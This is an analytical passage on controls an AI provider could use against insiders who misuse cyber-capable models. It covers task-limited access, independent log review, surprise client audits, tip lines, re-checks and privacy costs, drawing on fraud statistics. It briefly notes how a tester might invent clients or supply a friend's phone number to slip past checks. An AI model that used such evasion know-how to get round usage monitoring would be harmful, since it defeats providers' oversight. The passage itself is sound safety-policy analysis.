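The study is a limited guide to AI misuse. It would have missed theft that left no trace in a restaurant's records, so some workers may have switched to subtler methods undetected. The thefts were also position-limited, so the result is more useful to employers who want to stop the accountant than to a provider that wants to stop the researcher. A waiter pocketing a few dollars probably gives up more readily than someone planning a ransomware attack. Still, the study measures what happened before and after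 a control was introduced, which ACFE's comparisons don't do.

### Making the controls work

**Access limited to a task** works best when the model acts through the provider's own systems, because the provider can block connections to any network that isn't on the approved list. If the model only writes code, the researcher can copy it to her own computer and use it on any target, so the limit depends on her keeping to it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* describes controls by workspace and by project, so access already has some boundaries of this kind. These controls identify the customer and the project, but don't establish whether the target's owner has agreed. Some honest work also doesn't fit a list, since someone who looks for flaws in widely used open-source software may have no single owner to ask.

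**Independent review** means the reviewer doesn't report to the person whose logs she reads. Examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness behind 19 percent of ACFE's cases and a lack of management review behind another 18 percent. A security firm that asks a junior analyst to review the logs of the partner who hired him has only a nominal control. The provider's staff are more independent but know less about the firm's clients. It would help if the provider picked the sessions and someone outside the tester's team explained them.

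Surprise audits, in which the provider calls a tester's client to confirm the job, don't need to be frequent. If a tester knows that the provider calls one client in 50, chosen at random, she has to consider the risk each time she invents a client, and after inventing 35 she is more likely than not to have been caught. The provider must find the phone number itself, because a number supplied by the tester could belong to a friend.

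**Tip lines** collect tips, the most common way employers uncover fraud. In ACFE's survey, organisations with a hotline detected fraud after a median of 12 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, though good management may explain part of the gap. The survey data support a much smaller effect of fraud awareness training than ACFE reports. ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71 percent of the employees who submitted one had been trained. But 67 percent of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so about that share of tipsters would have had training even if it made no difference.

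An AI provider would have to publicize its tip line beyond its customers. The victim of a break-in has no reason to suspect that a particular model was involved, and a colleague of the offender who does suspect one may work for a firm that would be liable for the damage. The line would need to accept anonymous reports and protect the people who make them from their employers.

**Expiry and re-checking** end access for people who have left the jobs that qualified them. If a provider re-checks everyone once a year, a person who leaves her job keeps her access for about six months on average, unless her employer reports the change. Quarterly checks reduce that to about six weeks. Re-checking can't replace monitoring because it doesn't detect a researcher who keeps her job and later decides to misuse her access, as many insiders seem to do.

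**Equal scrutiny for senior users** is the hardest of these to maintain, because senior people approve the budget for scrutiny. Examiners named the override of controls about as often in frauds by ordinary employees as in frauds by owners and executives. The executives' cases differed in that examiners cited a "poor tone at the top" as the main weakness in 20 percent of them. The reason to watch senior users as closely as junior ones is therefore the size of the losses. A provider could apply its rules according to what an account can do, so that the head of a testing firm who has access to the most permissive model gets the most attention.

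Separate controls can each miss a problem that would be obvious to one person who saw all the information, as happened with the Navy Yard gunman. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a control, taken from American government guidance, that calls for an organisation to analyse technical and non-technical information about insiders together. The United States requires organisations that handle classified information to run such programmes. The control covers an organisation's own staff, but a provider could adapt it to customers by having the same analyst review a user's unusual run of requests, a tip about her and a notice that she has lost her job.

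### Privacy and friction

These controls require the provider to keep and read what people type. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which is designed to monitor usage while preserving privacy. But a tool that shows only general patterns also hides an individual user's misuse. As a compromise, reviewers could see sessions without names and need a second person's approval to learn who the user is.

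Security work makes the problem worse, because the logs describe weaknesses that system owners may not have repaired yet. A provider that keeps a year of logs holds a list of ways into its customers' networks. Outsiders would like to steal that list, and the provider's own reviewers can read it, so they become insiders who need watching too. Keeping logs for a shorter time reduces the danger, but investigators need old logs to trace a fraud or intrusion that took a year to discover.

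The number of staff needed is easier to estimate. If reading a session and checking its context takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 sessions a week needs about a dozen full-time people. That is a small number for a large AI company, but answering the reviewers' questions is a considerable burden for a small security firm. Status checks take less staff time because most of the work happens once, and much of the remaining burden falls on people the provider turns away, who have little chance to complain.

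Monitoring can also harm honest people. The National Research Council warned that employees may become anxious and less productive if they know that a routine test could wrongly put them under suspicion. Productivity rose in the restaurants, but software that looks for missing payments puts fewer people under suspicion than a lie detector does. Waiters also had to accept the software or find another job, whereas a security firm that tires of its provider's audits can switch to an open model. If enough honest firms do that, the provider will monitor a smaller share of the people who might misuse AI.
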